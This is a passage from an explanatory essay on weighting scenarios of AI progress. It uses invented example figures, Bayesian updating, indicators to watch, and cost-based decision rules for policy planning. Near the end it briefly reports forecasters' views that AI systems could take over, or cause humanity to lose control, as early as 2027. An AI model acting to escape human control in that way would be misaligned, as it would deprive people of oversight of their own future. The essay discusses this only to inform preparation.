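A reader has to give each future a probability to combine them into a forecast. The British scenarios don't suit this, because the Government Office for Science says they aren't mutually exclusive and the real future will include elements of each. The four OECD shapes work better if each covers a separate range of outcomes.

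The numbers in this example are invented. They measure progress over the next ten years in years of progress at today's pace. A 5 means that AI advances as far in those ten years as it would in five years at today's pace.

| Future | Probability | Progress in ten years | Contribution to the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | 10% | 0 | 0 |
| Slows | 25% | 5 | 1.25 |
| Continues | 40% | 10 | 4 |
| Accelerates | 25% | 30 | 7.5 |

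The median is 10 years of progress, because the two slower futures have a combined probability of 35% and adding the third brings the total to 75%. The mean is 12.75 years, and 59% of it comes from acceleration, which has a probability of 25%.

The mean therefore depends heavily on how much progress acceleration would bring, which is the hardest number to estimate. If it brought 60 years of progress instead of 30, the mean would rise to 20.25 and the median would stay at 10. The mean can look precise even when most of it comes from a guess about the most extreme scenario.

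It is often more useful to ask how likely AI is to reach a given milestone within the decade. Suppose a milestone is eight years away at today's pace. AI reaches it in time if progress continues at that pace or accelerates, which has a 65% probability. The probability is 90% for a milestone four years away and 25% for one 15 years away. Someone who used only the median speed would expect AI to reach the first two milestones and rule out the third.

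A single total also doesn't show when the progress happens. Five years' worth of progress could mean half speed for the whole decade, or full speed until 2031 and then none. The second path would reach each milestone sooner, and until 2031 it would look exactly like a decade of full-speed progress.

### Updating on new evidence

Weights should change when evidence arrives. Bayes' rule says to multiply each probability by the likelihood, meaning the chance of seeing this evidence if that future were the true one. Dividing by the total then makes the results add up to 100%. Suppose that the evidence is a year of unusually fast progress, and that a forecaster chooses these likelihoods:

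| Future | Before | Likelihood | Product | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | 10% | 0.05 | 0.005 | 2% |
| Slows | 25% | 0.1 | 0.025 | 10% |
| Continues | 40% | 0.2 | 0.08 | 31% |
| Accelerates | 25% | 0.6 | 0.15 | 58% |

The mean rises from 12.75 to about 21 years of progress. The median jumps from 10 to 30, partly because there are only four possible outcomes.

The arithmetic is not in dispute, so nearly all the disagreement is about the likelihoods. By choosing 0.1 for a slowdown and 0.6 for acceleration, the forecaster assumes that a fast year is six times as likely in a decade of acceleration as in one where progress slows. A critic could reply that a fast year now is compatible with a slow decade. If Toby Ord is right that progress will slow from 2027, we would expect to see a burst in 2026 first. With likelihoods of 0.3, 0.35, 0.4 and 0.6, the probability of acceleration would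 rise only from 25% to 35%.

The critic seems partly right. The 0.1 is too low for anyone who takes seriously Ord's argument or an electricity shortage around 2030, because both allow for several more fast years before a slowdown. But the critic also has to explain why the speed-up at Anthropic appears to come from AI's own work, which would keep progress accelerating under some versions of the feedback model.

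A forecaster can easily count the same evidence twice. Applying the first set of likelihoods again for a second report would raise the probability of acceleration from 58% to 83%. That would be correct if the second report were separate evidence, but Anthropic's statement to investors after METR's study, for example, was only partly separate.

Nobody should give any of the four futures a probability of zero, because no later evidence could raise it. The 2% left for a stop can still grow. If the frontier then stayed flat for two years, the probability of a stop would return to about 25%, assuming such a flat period is 40 times as likely in a stopped future as in a continuing or accelerating one, and nearly three times as likely as in a slowing one.

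### Signs to watch

The first two rows of the next table extend the measurements described earlier, starting from an ECI of 166 and a horizon of about 40 hours in September 2026. The compute row uses the growth rate from Hobbs and colleagues, and the other rows follow the Government Office for Science's descriptions of 2030.

| Sign | Slower | Steady | Faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top ECI score in September 2027 | Well below 181 | About 181 | About 195 or more |
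| 50% software horizon in September 2027 | 130 hours or less | 320 to 400 hours | Well above 400 hours |
| Yearly growth in training compute | Well below 4-fold | About 4-fold | No threshold, as better methods could drive this |
| Learning after release | AI retains few new skills | Regular retraining partly makes up for this | AI learns continuously |
| AI research | AI speeds it up but can't run it | AI does much of it, with diminishing returns | Each model greatly speeds up work on the next |
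| Robots | Repetitive tasks in controlled places | Some tasks in everyday settings | Complex tasks in many industries |

The 130-hour figure follows from the OECD's seven-month doubling time. In the OECD paper, it indicated steady progress, but after the faster growth of recent years it would mean a marked slowdown.

A flat public index would be weaker evidence of a stall than it seems, because progress could be accelerating inside companies that had stopped releasing their strongest models. In the Take-Off scenario, for example, the companies and the American government hold back the best systems, and the public has access only to systems about six months behind them. Outside evaluators with access to unreleased models could tell whether progress had really stalled, and whether the cause was a deliberate pause, after which progress might resume quickly, or methods that had stopped working.

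The gap between open-weight and closed models is another ambiguous sign. The Government Office for Science puts the gap at about three months and thinks slower progress at the frontier might narrow it, but also notes that it has shrunk during rapid progress. Falling share prices are ambiguous too. In Slow Burn, a market correction in 2028 ruins many start-ups, but the largest technology companies come through it well.

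### Deciding without knowing the speed

The Government Office for Science recommends that officials test each proposed policy against all five scenarios and look for the places where it fails. They can also work backwards from a future they want to the steps that would lead there, or add a shock, such as the failure of a safety check that everyone had relied on. The earlier edition, the *AI 2030 Scenarios Report*, described the aim as a course of action that can withstand a range of conditions.

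The Department of Health and Social Care, which runs health policy in England, used only the three scenarios with the highest capability. It assumed advanced AI and concentrated on how the health system would use it. This saves effort, but it can't expose plans that fail if progress slows. For example, a plan to fill staff shortages in 2030 with AI systems that don't yet exist would pass under all three scenarios.

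Some steps are useful however fast AI improves. A hospital that organizes its records well can get more from today's models and switch to better ones as they arrive. A contract that lets the hospital change suppliers makes it easier to adopt a much better model if one appears next year, and still gives the hospital some bargaining power if none does.

Other steps pay off only if progress is fast, such as a scheme to support millions of office workers who lose their jobs within two years. Suppose a step costs *C*, avoids a loss of *L* if progress accelerates, and achieves nothing otherwise. It is worth taking if the probability of acceleration is greater than

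*C* / *L*

Disputes about speed matter most for expensive steps. An emergency plan that costs £10 million and would avoid losses of £1 billion is worth having at any probability above 1%, so the forecaster at 58% and the critic at 35% should both pay for it without waiting to settle their argument. A £400 million programme with the same benefit needs a probability above 40%, so the forecaster should support it and the critic should oppose it.

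Acting on an overestimate or an underestimate of the speed of AI progress can cause harm. A health service that had stopped training radiologists in 2016, when Geoffrey Hinton predicted their replacement, would now be badly short of them. If a government plans for steady progress and AI suddenly advances faster, it may have to write rules during a crisis, and some of the damage might be permanent.

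Whether to plan on the median or on the fast tail depends on how these two costs compare. Suppose that a planner must choose one amount of progress to prepare for. Each year of progress she isn't ready for costs *u*, and each year she prepares for unnecessarily costs *o*. Her expected cost is lowest if she chooses the smallest amount whose cumulative probability reaches

*u* / (*u* + *o*)

With the original weights, she should plan on the median of 10 years of progress if being unready and overpreparing are equally bad. The three slower futures add up to 75%, so she should prepare for 30 years of progress only if being unready is more than three times as bad as overpreparing. With the updated weights, the slower futures add up to 42%, and preparing for the fast future makes sense even if overpreparing is somewhat worse than being unready.

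The median speed is therefore a reasonable basis for most ordinary decisions. A school that writes a syllabus or a firm that buys software can correct a mistake within a year or two, and acting too late harms it about as much as acting too early. Planning everything around the fastest future would waste money, and repeated false alarms would make people less willing to listen to the next warning.

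The case for planning for the fastest scenarios is much stronger when a mistake can't be undone. Mowshowitz argues on his blog, thezvi, that AI could advance far enough in 2027 for humanity to lose control of its future, which he considers unlikely but realistic. He thinks a plan is bad if it needs more time than that, or if it has no fallback if that doesn't happen in 2027. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months and wants development to pause until safety and security are much better.

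But an enormous possible loss doesn't justify every precaution. *L* is the loss that a step would avoid, so a plan with a one in a hundred chance of preventing a catastrophe has a hundredth of the benefit of a plan that is certain to prevent it. Mowshowitz says he has seen no plan that would make superintelligence likely to go well if someone built it in 2027. If he is right, the chance of very fast progress is mainly a reason to gain time, and a weaker reason to spend heavily on preparations that would probably fail.

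Waiting for clearer signs is often sensible, but only for steps that people can complete quickly. At one doubling every four months, the time horizon grows about 23-fold in 18 months, so a government that needs 18 months to train inspectors can't wait until acceleration is obvious. It could instead pass the necessary law and train a small team now, then expand the team if the top ECI score in September 2027 is above 188, halfway between the steady and fast projections.
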